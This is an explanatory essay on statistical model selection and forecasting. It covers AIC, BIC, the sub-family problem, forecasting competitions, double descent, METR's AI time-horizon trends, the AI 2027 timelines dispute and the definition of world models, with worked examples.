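The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, has a different penalty:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

With eight or more observations, ln n is greater than 2, so BIC penalises each parameter more heavily than AIC does. In the fertiliser example, A's BIC minus B's is n/16 + 1 − ln n on average. The formula is not meant for samples of three or fewer. From 4 to 44 results, the average difference is negative, so BIC tends to favour A, even though A predicts worse than B from 17 to 44.

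That would be a defect if BIC were meant to estimate predictive accuracy, but according to Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, the two criteria estimate different things. AIC estimates how well the best-fitting member of a family will predict new data. BIC estimates how well the members of the family fit the present data on average. A Bayesian combines that average with the family's prior probability (its probability before the data are seen) to find how probable the family is. If the fertiliser did nothing, AIC would still favour B in about 16 per cent of data sets, however many results the grower collected, while for BIC that share would shrink towards zero. So BIC suits a grower who has plenty of data and wants to know whether the fertiliser works, and AIC suits one who wants to forecast the next harvest. Sober warns that this doesn't settle which criterion predicts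 better in practice, because a formula derived for one purpose may also serve another.

The Bayesian has to give some prior probability to a gain of exactly 0. Sober finds such assignments hard to justify for curves, and compares them to expecting a dart thrown at a mile-long line to land exactly at its start. But there can be a good reason for one. If the fertiliser might be just coloured sand, a gain of exactly 0 is a serious possibility.

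Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, treats choosing a model as a data compression problem. The modeller chooses the model that gives the shortest total message, counting the description of the model and the description of the data using that model. To send the yields with model B, the grower first has to send the estimated average. Sending it to a useful precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits, or 2 bits for 16 results and 3.3 bits for 100. B is worth using only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than that. This penalty is the same as BIC's apart from the units, and the two methods agree for large samples.

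The length of a message depends on its language. Sober illustrates this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which here applies to things that are green before 2050 and blue afterwards. In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than the claim that emeralds will change from green to blue in 2050. In a language that has "grue" but no words for ordinary colours, the second claim is shorter, because it becomes "all emeralds are grue". The choice of language is a practical matter for someone who only wants to compress a file, but anyone who treats a short description as a sign of truth or accuracy has to explain why its language is the right one.

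### Forster and Sober's argument

Philosophers had long held that data alone can't determine which form of curve to fit, and that simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory has to decide. Forster and Sober used Akaike's theorem to argue that the data can support one form over another. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A scientist who chooses between families of curves wants predictive accuracy. A family has it to the extent that its best-fitting member, fitted to one data set, will on average fit further data from the same source.
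2. Fit to past data overstates predictive accuracy, because some of the fit is to chance variation.
3. By Akaike's theorem, the overstatement averages one unit of ln L for each adjustable parameter.
4. The number of adjustable parameters measures how simple a family is, with fewer parameters making it simpler.
5. Therefore, if two families fit the data equally well, the simpler one has the higher estimated predictive accuracy. If the more complex family fits better, the scientist can calculate whether the improvement outweighs the penalty.

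None of these premises states that nature is simple. The conclusion is also only about predictive accuracy, and the fertiliser example shows why it can't be extended to truth. B allows any average gain, including 0, so B is true whenever A is, and A can never be more probable than B. Karl Popper raised the same objection against Harold Jeffreys, who wanted to give simpler equations a higher prior probability. Bayesians can avoid this objection by comparing A with the claim that the gain is not 0, but that claim is different from B.

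A grower with five results might be certain that the fertiliser has some effect and still predict better by assuming the effect is 0. Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, observes that scientists often don't reject models they know to be false. This can be reasonable if they want predictions.

Norton thinks that describing AIC in terms of predictive accuracy understates what it does, because he regards it as a way of seeking the true probability distribution. He is right that no constant prediction could beat 0.5, the true average. But the grower can't identify that average from five results, and must choose between predicting 0, which is off by 0.5, and using an estimate that is typically off by about 0.9. A false model can come closer to the truth than a true one whose parameter the grower has estimated badly, and AIC measures this closeness.

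### The sub-family problem

Forster and Sober raised a difficulty for their own argument. Suppose the grower averages the five results and then announces model C, in which the average gain is 1.1 kg. C has no adjustable parameters, because the grower has written the number into the model. It fits as well as B, so its AIC is 19.8, lower than A's 21.3 and B's 21.8. Yet its prediction is the same as B's, and a grower who always works this way has B's expected error of 0.8. Any modeller can use this trick to escape the penalty for complexity. For a cubic curve, which has four parameters, the trick lowers the AIC by 8.

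They replied that an unbiased method can still produce an estimate that we know is wrong. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 7 kg, and someone tosses a coin and adds 10 kg for heads or subtracts 10 kg for tails. Over many weighings these changes cancel, so the method is unbiased. But anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that 17 kg is too high. In the same way, C's score would be right on average if we kept C fixed and collected new data sets, but we know that the score is too good for the data set that produced C.

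Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, accept most of this reply but think it applies to too many cases. Forster and Sober attribute the error to a family that has few parameters and lies close to the data. Suppose a chemist had calculated a gain of 1.1 kg from the fertiliser's ingredients before anyone planted anything. The chemist's model is identical to C, so it has no adjustable parameters and fits just as closely. But in this case the match is strong evidence that the model will predict well.

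Fatollahi and Alishahi resolve this by asking what would have happened with different data. If the five results had averaged −0.3, the grower would have announced −0.3 and again matched the results perfectly, whereas the chemist would still have predicted 1.1. So the grower's method overstates accuracy every time, and the chemist's does not. Fatollahi and Alishahi checked this on ten million simulated data sets, measuring in units of ln L. Fixing the best-fitting cubic after seeing the data overstated the model's accuracy by 4.00 on average, one unit for each hidden parameter. They also fixed one cubic in advance, close to the truth, and looked at the data sets whose best-fitting cubic happened to fall near it. In those cases the overstatement was only 0.43, while the fixed model led the whole cubic family by 3.22, so most of its lead was genuine.

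They conclude that a model should be a candidate only if there is a reason to consider it that doesn't depend on the current data. This also excludes a less obvious version of the trick. If a grower lists "the gain is 0.1", "the gain is 0.2" and so on up to 5 before planting, one entry is almost sure to match the results by luck, even though none was tailored to them. The longer the list, the more the best match's score overstates its accuracy. In Bayesian terms, a value nobody had a reason to single out has a prior probability of zero, which stays zero however well the value fits the data. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy also offer a Bayesian answer, based on a method related to minimum description length.

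The requirement solves the problem, but it takes away some of what made AIC attractive. Norton recalls that philosophers were struck in 1994 by a rule for simplicity that anyone could apply mechanically. He points out that the formula doesn't distinguish a model that is really simple from one with a hidden parameter. To tell them apart, someone has to know how the modeller arrived at the model, and published work doesn't always make that clear.

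### Is the number of parameters a measure of simplicity?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists several other meanings of simplicity, such as positing fewer kinds of thing, making fewer extraneous assumptions or giving a more unified explanation. These meanings can conflict. Model A has fewer parameters than Model B, but it assumes more, because a grower who uses it has to assume a particular gain.

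Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, objects that Forster and Sober never justify their fourth premise. People judge sin x to be simpler than sin x + cos x, although neither expression has any parameters to count. The count can also depend on how the formula is written. The expression a/r² seems to have one parameter and ab/r² two, although they describe the same curves. We could count the product ab as one parameter, but in Newton's law of gravity a and b would be the masses of two different bodies. Bonk proposes that people instead judge simplicity by past success. Scientists find straight lines simple because lines have worked so often, and if nature had been different they might have found some other curve simple.

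Forster and Sober can give up the word "simplicity" without losing the result about prediction. AIC's penalty depends on the number of independent ways fitting can change the model's predictions. If only the product ab affects the predictions, there is one such way, however many letters the formula contains. If the data cover many bodies and the modeller has to estimate each mass, there are more. Forster made a similar reply to critics who redescribed the hypotheses in words like "grue", pointing out that redescription doesn't change the number of dimensions. This defence works, but by making it Forster and Sober would concede Bonk's main point that AIC does not vindicate simplicity in the everyday sense.

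Shrinkage raises a harder problem for counting parameters. A grower who uses half of B's estimate still estimates one number from the data, but the prediction follows chance variation only half as far. The gap between its errors on past and new results is 4/n, half of B's, so the correct penalty is 1 instead of 2. Akaike's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to parameters set to their best-fitting values. But a model can be less prone to overfitting than its number of parameters suggests, and this may also be true of very large neural networks.

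### Simplicity as a stand-in for background facts

Norton thinks no general principle favours simple hypotheses. When scientists appeal to simplicity and succeed, he argues, they succeed because of some fact about the particular case. For AIC, the main fact is that the data came from a process of the assumed kind, with random noise. Akaike derived the penalty by asking which model would do best on average over all the data sets that such a process could produce, and we then interpret the penalty as a reward for simplicity.

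Norton uses an easier problem to show how such a penalty can arise. Suppose three error-free points lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and we want a family in which only one curve passes through them all. We can score each family by the number of points it hits minus its number of parameters, and accept it if the score is not negative. Straight lines score 3 − 2 = 1, so we accept them. Cubics score 3 − 4 = −1, and we reject them because many different cubics pass through the same three points. The penalty for extra parameters here comes only from requiring a unique curve.

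The fertiliser example partly supports Norton. A model D that sets the average gain at 3 kg has no adjustable parameters and is as simple as A, but its squared bias is 6.25, so B predicts better than D from the first result. A does well because 0 happens to be near the true gain, and the grower probably included it because many products of this kind do little. But the data also help to tell A and D apart, since D's AIC on the five results is 24.3, the worst of all the models. Forster and Sober never claimed that simplicity is enough without fit, so D is not a counterexample to their argument.

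Norton is more persuasive about how far the argument extends. Forster and Sober applied it to the choice between Copernicus's astronomy and Ptolemy's. Norton objects that this dispute did not essentially depend on random error in the observations. Bonk adds that the greater simplicity of Copernicus's system did nothing to persuade Tycho Brahe, who was a very careful observer. Akaike's theorem gives no reason to prefer a theory with fewer parameters when the dispute has little to do with random error.

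It also gives no guarantee about new conditions. Wayne Myrvold and William Harper found cases where AIC selects a hypothesis that extrapolates badly beyond the data. Norton replies that we can expect good extrapolation only if the truth lies within the models under consideration. That defends the theorem but doesn't help a forecaster who can't check whether the truth lies within them, which is one reason to look at the results of forecasting competitions. The grower has the same problem when moving to a field with different soil. The average gain there might be 3 kg, and A's low AIC on the old plots would be no reason to predict 0.

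## What forecasting records show about simple and complex models

Forecasters often can't check in advance whether the assumptions of Akaike's theorem hold, but they can compare how accurately simple and complex methods have predicted past outcomes. Simple methods mostly did better in older records, but complex ones have won the largest competitions since 2018.

### Green and Armstrong's review

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, searched for studies that compared the accuracy of simple and complex methods, and found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. In 81 of them, or 84 per cent, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were on average 27 per cent larger. One of the papers, by Schnaars and Bavuso, tested seven methods on 15 weekly economic indicators. Forecasting no change was the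 most accurate method on average, with errors half those of the most complex method.

The result depends on Green and Armstrong's unusual definition of a simple method as one that the people who use its forecasts can understand. They explicitly ignore the number of variables. They count Andreas Graefe's 27-variable model of US presidential elections as simple. Graefe took the variables from nine published models and gave them all equal weight. The model's error was 29 per cent lower than that of the best of the nine. It has many variables but few fitted parameters, because Graefe didn't estimate the weights from past elections. Its success is evidence against fitting too many parameters to a short record, but not against using many variables.

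Green and Armstrong also count an average of several forecasts as simple, which Brighton and Gigerenzer dispute. Averages often do well, so how they are labeled affects the comparison between simple and complex methods.

The review has other weaknesses. Green and Armstrong decided themselves which methods were simple, counted ties in favour of simplicity, and included papers from a journal issue that their article introduced. They did repeatedly ask other researchers for contrary evidence, and they published their ratings. But they called their estimates crude and did not claim to have found every study. The researchers who wrote one paper on neural networks disagreed with how the review interpreted their results.

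Some of the evidence came from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started in 1982. Entrants forecast many series of figures, such as monthly sales, and the organisers compare the forecasts with later values the entrants haven't seen. Green and Armstrong calculated that the simpler methods' errors were 34 per cent smaller than those of the complex ones in the first competition, 27 per cent smaller in the second and only about 1 per cent smaller in the third, in 2000. They suggest that entrants had learned which complex methods failed badly and stopped entering them. Complex methods may also have improved, and the next two competitions support that explanation.

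### The M4 and M5 competitions

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 time series. According to the University of Nicosia, which organised the competition, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a neural network with a standard statistical method and was almost 10 per cent more accurate than the benchmark, a simple average of statistical forecasts. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than that benchmark, and five of them didn't beat a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change.

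Machine learning did much better two years later. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (2020), by Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, describes a contest to forecast daily sales at ten Walmart stores for 28 days. Entrants had more than five years of sales data, plus prices, promotions and special events. They forecast 42,840 series, from sales of one product in one store to total sales across all stores. The best of the 24 benchmarks was exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past sales weighted toward recent days.

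YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won with an error 22.4 per cent lower than the benchmark's. Im used LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Im trained 220 such models and averaged six of them for each series. Each of the top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by more than 14 per cent.

However, only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5 per cent, beat the exponential smoothing benchmark, and fewer than half beat the simplest benchmark, a forecast of no change. A shop would probably have done better using exponential smoothing than hiring a team at random. Another 257 teams had submitted a forecast that would have beaten exponential smoothing, but chose a different one for the final. Makridakis and colleagues think misleading scores on the validation data probably led them to do so.

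These results don't flatly contradict Green and Armstrong, who mostly compared simple methods with a typical complex one. M5 shows that the best complex methods can be far more accurate than simple ones. It is weaker evidence about typical complex methods, because most teams didn't reveal their methods and some may have used simple methods badly.

### When complexity helps

The M5 data suited complex methods because it contained so many related series. A model trained on one product has fewer than 2,000 daily figures, many of them zeros, while one trained on all 3,049 products in a store has nearly six million. The larger model can learn how a holiday or a price cut affects sales from other products and apply this to a product with a short history. Essentially all of the 50 best teams trained models on many series together. This was harder with the M4 series, which were mostly unrelated.

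Complexity also helped more when the series had a stable pattern. On average, the 50 best methods had errors about 40 per cent lower than those of exponential smoothing for total sales, but only about 3 per cent lower for single products. Chance purchases largely cancel out in the total, which leaves the trend and the weekly cycle, but they dominate the sales of a product that sells a few units a week.

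A complex method has less of an advantage when the process may change before the date being forecast. M5's forecasts covered only 28 days. Fildes, Wei and Ismail forecast air passenger traffic one to three years ahead, and found that exponential smoothing had errors 10.8 per cent lower than the average of ten complex econometric models. The econometric models used more information, but this didn't make up for their complexity.

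Since M5, several companies have trained large neural networks on huge collections of series, and each network can forecast a new series without further fitting. In 2025, researchers at Amazon published fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks. These pretrained forecasters took the top places on it, ahead of standard statistical methods. This extends the M5 lesson, since the network learns from other series what it couldn't learn from a short one. The comparison is fair only if the training data didn't include the test series or close copies of them, which is hard to check in collections this large. The number of parameters also predicted accuracy poorly. TiRex, a pretrained forecaster from 2025 with 35 million parameters, did better on a leading benchmark than competing models several times its size.

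### Double descent

Pretrained forecasters and other neural networks can have more parameters than data points, and many of them still predict well. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the theory of overfitting predicts. The error peaks when the model has about enough parameters to fit the past data exactly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. In one of their experiments, with models trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the error peaked at about 10,000 parameters per digit class and was lowest for the largest models.

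We can calculate the effect in a small example, using a formula that Belkin, Daniel Hsu and Ji Xu derived. Suppose a grower wants to predict the yield of a plot from up to 100 soil measurements and has data from 40 plots. The measurements are independent and normally distributed. Together they account for a variance of 1 in the yield, with an equal share each, and chance adds a variance of 0.1. Let p be the number of measurements the grower uses and u = 1 − p/100 the variance due to those left out. For p up to 38, the expected squared error of the usual least-squares fit is

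(u + 0.1)(1 + p/(39 − p))

With more than 40 measurements, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the 40 plots exactly. Suppose the grower chooses the set whose squares have the smallest sum. For p of 42 or more, the expected error is then

(1 − u)(1 − 40/p) + (u + 0.1)(1 + 40/(p − 41))

| Measurements used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 3.47 |
| 38 | 28.1 |
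| 42 | 27.9 |
| 60 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 0.77 |

With about 40 measurements, the grower has almost no choice of coefficients and often needs very large ones to match the chance variation. With 100, many sets of coefficients fit the past data exactly, and the set with the smallest coefficients makes less extreme predictions elsewhere.

The largest model is best here because each measurement matters a little. Suppose instead that one measurement accounts for 0.9 of the variance and the other 99 share the remaining 0.1. A grower who uses only that measurement has an expected error of 0.21, while one who uses all 100 still has an error of 0.77. So the second descent doesn't always bring the error below that of the best small model.

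In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that such results need no new theory. A modeller can avoid overfitting by allowing only a few functions, or by allowing many and giving a soft preference to the simpler ones. One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on large coefficients that is stronger for higher powers of x. The fitted curve stays close to a line when the data do, but it can bend if the data clearly bend. Wilson thinks large neural networks are similarly biased towards simpler functions, partly because of their structure, even without an explicit penalty.

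Models with fewer parameters therefore predict better when the modeller fits each parameter freely and has few data points for each, as in the top half of the table, but not in general. When the fitting procedure favours some solutions over others, as shrinkage does, the number of parameters is an unreliable guide to how well a model predicts. Favouring some solutions helps only if they suit the problem, and in the example with one strong cause they did not.

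### How METR's trend depends on modelling choices

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a system can complete, measured by the time skilled people need. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) published horizons for 14 systems based on 228 tasks, and fitted trends with a constant doubling time. The doubling time was 196.5 days on data since 2019, but 88.6 days on data since 2024.

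The most capable system in that table, Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. To extend a trend by a year, a forecaster multiplies that horizon by 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
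| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

All three forecasts come from the same kind of model, with one parameter for the level and one for the growth rate. The forecaster can't use AIC to choose among them, because AIC compares models fitted to the same data. If the forecaster picks a start date after seeing the results, the date is in effect a hidden third parameter, like the number the grower wrote into model C.

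The longest record has the most data, but its first three points come from METR's older set of tasks. The shortest record is better if growth sped up around 2024, but it contains few systems, and METR gave no confidence interval for its doubling time. The starting value is also uncertain, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Even starting from 729 minutes, the slow trend gives 44 hours, less than the 49 hours the fast trend gives starting from 170 minutes.

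The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR moved to the new set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. A researcher on the original study, writing for METR (2026), warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

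In March, METR (2026) examined the model behind each horizon. In that model, the probability that a system completes a task of length t is

1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the system's 50 per cent horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula makes failure on very short tasks almost impossible, so a few such failures force a low β, which can push h up. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it put at 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the system succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the estimate dropped to 9 hours, although the altered record was better than the real one.

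METR then tested alternative models by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The most accurate model used a single β for all systems, which for 20 systems means 21 parameters instead of 40. METR concluded that estimating a separate β for each system added more noise than it was worth. Using a single β lowers the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon to a little over 8 hours.

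Other reasonable choices had effects of a similar size. When METR excluded the 34 public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and for that date the slow trend predicted a horizon of about 7 hours and the fast trend about 9. So Opus 4.6 is ahead of the fast trend on the full set of tasks but close to the slow trend on the private tasks alone. METR still considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of model, because the choice of tasks can change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

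A more flexible model can also do better on these data. METR assumes that difficulty for AI systems rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaces the line with a curve, which gave better predictions in cross-validation on 228 tasks and 26 systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore have come from systems moving through this easier range. Added flexibility probably helped here, but hurt when METR used separate slopes, because Fithian's extra parameters describe one curve for all the systems, whereas each of METR's slopes depended on the results of a single system.

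By May 2026, METR's tasks were too short to test either of the two outer forecasts. A notice added that month to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to grow exponentially. AI systems did worse when the work required judgment. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A trend fitted to tasks that a computer can score may not apply to work that requires judgment.

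### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

The doubling time may not be constant, since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's systems have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check only part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

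The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built acceleration into its April 2025 model of when an AI system would match the best programmers at an AI company. The model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In one version, which started from METR's time horizons, the forecasters gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. This version also included speed-ups from AI assistance with research. The forecasters chose ranges for these quantities, largely by judgment, and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges.

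In a long critique published in June 2025, the blogger titotal objected, among other things, that the accelerating curve reaches an infinite horizon at a fixed date, almost regardless of where it starts. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. A horizon 20 doublings away arrives after 39.5 months, and one 30 doublings away after 43.1 months. So if today's systems had a horizon a thousand times shorter, the forecast would move by less than four months, compared with 45 months if every doubling took 4.5 months.

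Titotal also argued that the accelerating curve matched METR's past data poorly, and that very different curves could fit the few available points. METR had found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. Titotal accepted rough models as an aid to thought but objected to people basing major life decisions on them.

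Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, acknowledged several errors and revised parts of it, but defended the possibility of acceleration. He argued that an AI system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. He also defended using uncertain models, because people who have to plan for the next few years will otherwise rely on intuition.

Titotal's criticism of the method is convincing. Running a model thousands of times shows what follows from the chosen ranges, but it adds no data about whether the ranges are right. The 10 per cent figure largely determined the date, and a dozen or so past horizons could not establish that figure. But leaving acceleration out is also an assumption, because an exponential sets it to zero. As with the grower's model A, that choice predicts well only if the true value is small. A forecaster who can't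 tell whether it is small should show the dates under both assumptions, so that readers can see how much the choice changes them.

Later evidence has not resolved the dispute. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report on Anthropic as putting progress several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The two are measuring different things, so research at Anthropic could be speeding up while the length of task OpenAI's systems can handle grows slowly.

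## What a world model is

A world model represents how an environment responds to actions, so it can be used to predict what would happen if a company or government acted differently. The trends in the previous section can't be used this way because their only input is the date.

### Three uses of the term

A person's "world model" often means their whole working picture of how the world works. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air. Anyone who sees it assumes there is a pool below, expects a splash within a second or two, and knows what would happen if the pool were empty. People never write down their world model in full, and they often can't say where a particular expectation came from. The forecasters who argued about *AI 2027* had different models of how AI research works, which is partly why later measurements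 didn't settle their argument.

Engineers use the term "world model" for a component of an AI system that has learned from data how the system's surroundings behave. In a robot, this component might predict the next camera image from the current image and the movement of the robot's arm. Researchers can copy the component, test it separately and often run it faster than real time.

In a safety proof, a world model is a set of equations or a program that people write to prove that a system will stay within stated limits. The proof applies to the real system only if the model describes it well enough, so people need to be able to read and check the model.

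These meanings are easy to confuse. Someone who says a chatbot "has a poor world model" may mean only that it gives bad answers about everyday events. That complaint doesn't imply that the chatbot contains a separate component for prediction, or that anyone could extract equations from it.

### States, actions and observations

Learned and handwritten world models share a mathematical core, which also fits many of the predictions people make in their heads. The environment is in some state s. An agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability

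P(s′ | s, a)

which means the probability of s′ given s and a. This rule is the environment's transition function. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. The state of a thrown ball, for example, includes its speed and direction as well as its position.

Suppose a warehouse robot carries a parcel to a shelf in two stages. It can drive each stage fast (1 minute) or slowly (4 minutes). On a dry floor it drops the parcel in 5 per cent of fast stages and 1 per cent of slow ones. On a wet floor the figures are 40 and 5 per cent. The floor is always dry in the first stage, but on one day in five it is wet in the second. If s is "halfway, carrying the parcel, wet floor ahead" and a is "drive fast", P gives "delivered" a probability of 0.6 and "dropped" a probability of 0.4.

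An agent often can't see the whole state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes this with a second rule, P(o | s), the probability of making observation o in state s. Suppose the robot's camera detects a shine on 90 per cent of wet floors but also on 10 per cent of dry ones. Before looking, the robot's program gives a wet floor a probability of 0.2. If the camera detects a shine, this rises to

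(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

The agent's actions come from a policy, not from the world model. A policy is a rule that determines the next action from the agent's task and its history of observations and actions. The designers define success with a reward, a score for what happens. Researchers call the whole arrangement a partially observable Markov decision process.

### Origins and rival definitions

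In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that living things hold "working models" of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them, according to Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). This fits well with Minsky's definition of a model as something we can use to answer questions about a target without an experiment. Around 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a control system with an extra module, the "world model", that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Around the same time, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined real experience, a learned model and planning in a single loop.

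Researchers still disagree about what counts as a world model. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), contrasts a narrow definition with a broad one. The narrow definition requires a learned transition function and a predictor of rewards. It is common in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The broad definition covers general-purpose simulators that support planning and questions about what would have happened otherwise.

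*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within a stated bound. Zhu defines it as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. A video generator that continues a clip but accepts no actions can satisfy Zhu's definition but not the one by Richens and colleagues. A table of transition probabilities that an engineer typed in by hand can satisfy Richens and colleagues' definition but not Zhu's, because it wasn't learned.

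Researchers also disagree about what a world model should predict. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that some require it to generate video, some require the video to respond to actions, and others want it to predict a compact internal description. Yann LeCun favours compact descriptions because he thinks reproducing every pixel wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that reproducing exact pixels is not the goal, but treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of what the compact description has lost. It defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing resources.

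For safety, the most important feature of a world model is that it responds to actions. Someone who wants to know whether a plan is dangerous needs to enter the plan and see what the model predicts. A video generator that doesn't accept actions may produce a realistic video of an accident, but nobody can use it to find out what would have prevented the accident.

### Planning with a world model

An agent plans by predicting the results of several possible sequences of actions and scoring them. It then takes the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens and corrects the plan.

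Suppose the warehouse robot earns 20 points for a delivery, loses 1 point per minute and stops if it drops the parcel. It has four sequences to compare. If it drives both stages fast, the second stage is worth 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18 points on a dry floor and 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11 on a wet one, or 16.6 on average when weighted by the chance of each. A fast first stage loses 1 point and leaves the robot with the parcel 95 per cent of the time, so the whole sequence is worth 0.95 × 16.6 − 1 = 14.8 points.

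| Plan | Expected score | Expected score if a drop costs 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, then fast | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Fast, then slow | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Slow, then fast | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| Slow, then slow | 11.5 | 10.9 |

In the last column, the world model is the same but the goal is different, so the best plan changes. Oh considers this a major advantage of world models, because an agent can learn once how its environment behaves and reuse that knowledge for new tasks.

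With the original goal, the robot sets off fast. If its camera detects a shine halfway, a fast second stage is worth 13.2 points and a slow one 15.2, so the robot slows down. If there is no shine, it keeps driving fast. A robot that looks and replans scores 15.3 on average, compared with 14.8 for one that sticks to the original plan.

Few real planners can list every sequence of actions, because ten possible actions at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ sequences. Some planners try only a sample, while other systems use imagined experience to train a policy that then acts without further search.

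Planning far ahead is also difficult because errors build up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, about 90 per cent of its 10-step predictions contain no error. For 100 steps the figure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and for 500 steps it is below 1 per cent. To get 90 per cent of 100-step predictions entirely right, the model would need to be about 99.9 per cent accurate at each step.

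The assumption that errors are independent can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. One wrong prediction may lead the imagined robot into a situation unlike anything in the training data, where the model makes more mistakes. But some errors disappear. For example, if the model places the robot two centimetres too far left just before it slots into a charging dock, docking corrects the error. Replanning also helps, because the agent acts on only the first step or two of each plan before it observes its surroundings again. Even so, Zidan and colleagues list the build-up of errors among the field's persistent problems in 2026.

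### Value equivalence

Some errors don't change what an agent should do. Suppose that when the robot drives fast on a wet floor, the parcel falls to the left 30 per cent of the time and to the right 10 per cent. A model with these two figures swapped is wrong about where parcels land, but it gives the same 60 per cent chance of delivery and leads to the same plan.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. Let v(s) be a number that says how good state s is, and let π be a policy. Planning programs repeatedly update v with a formula known as the Bellman operator:

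T v(s) = average of [r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over the actions π might choose and the next states the model predicts. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions v if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

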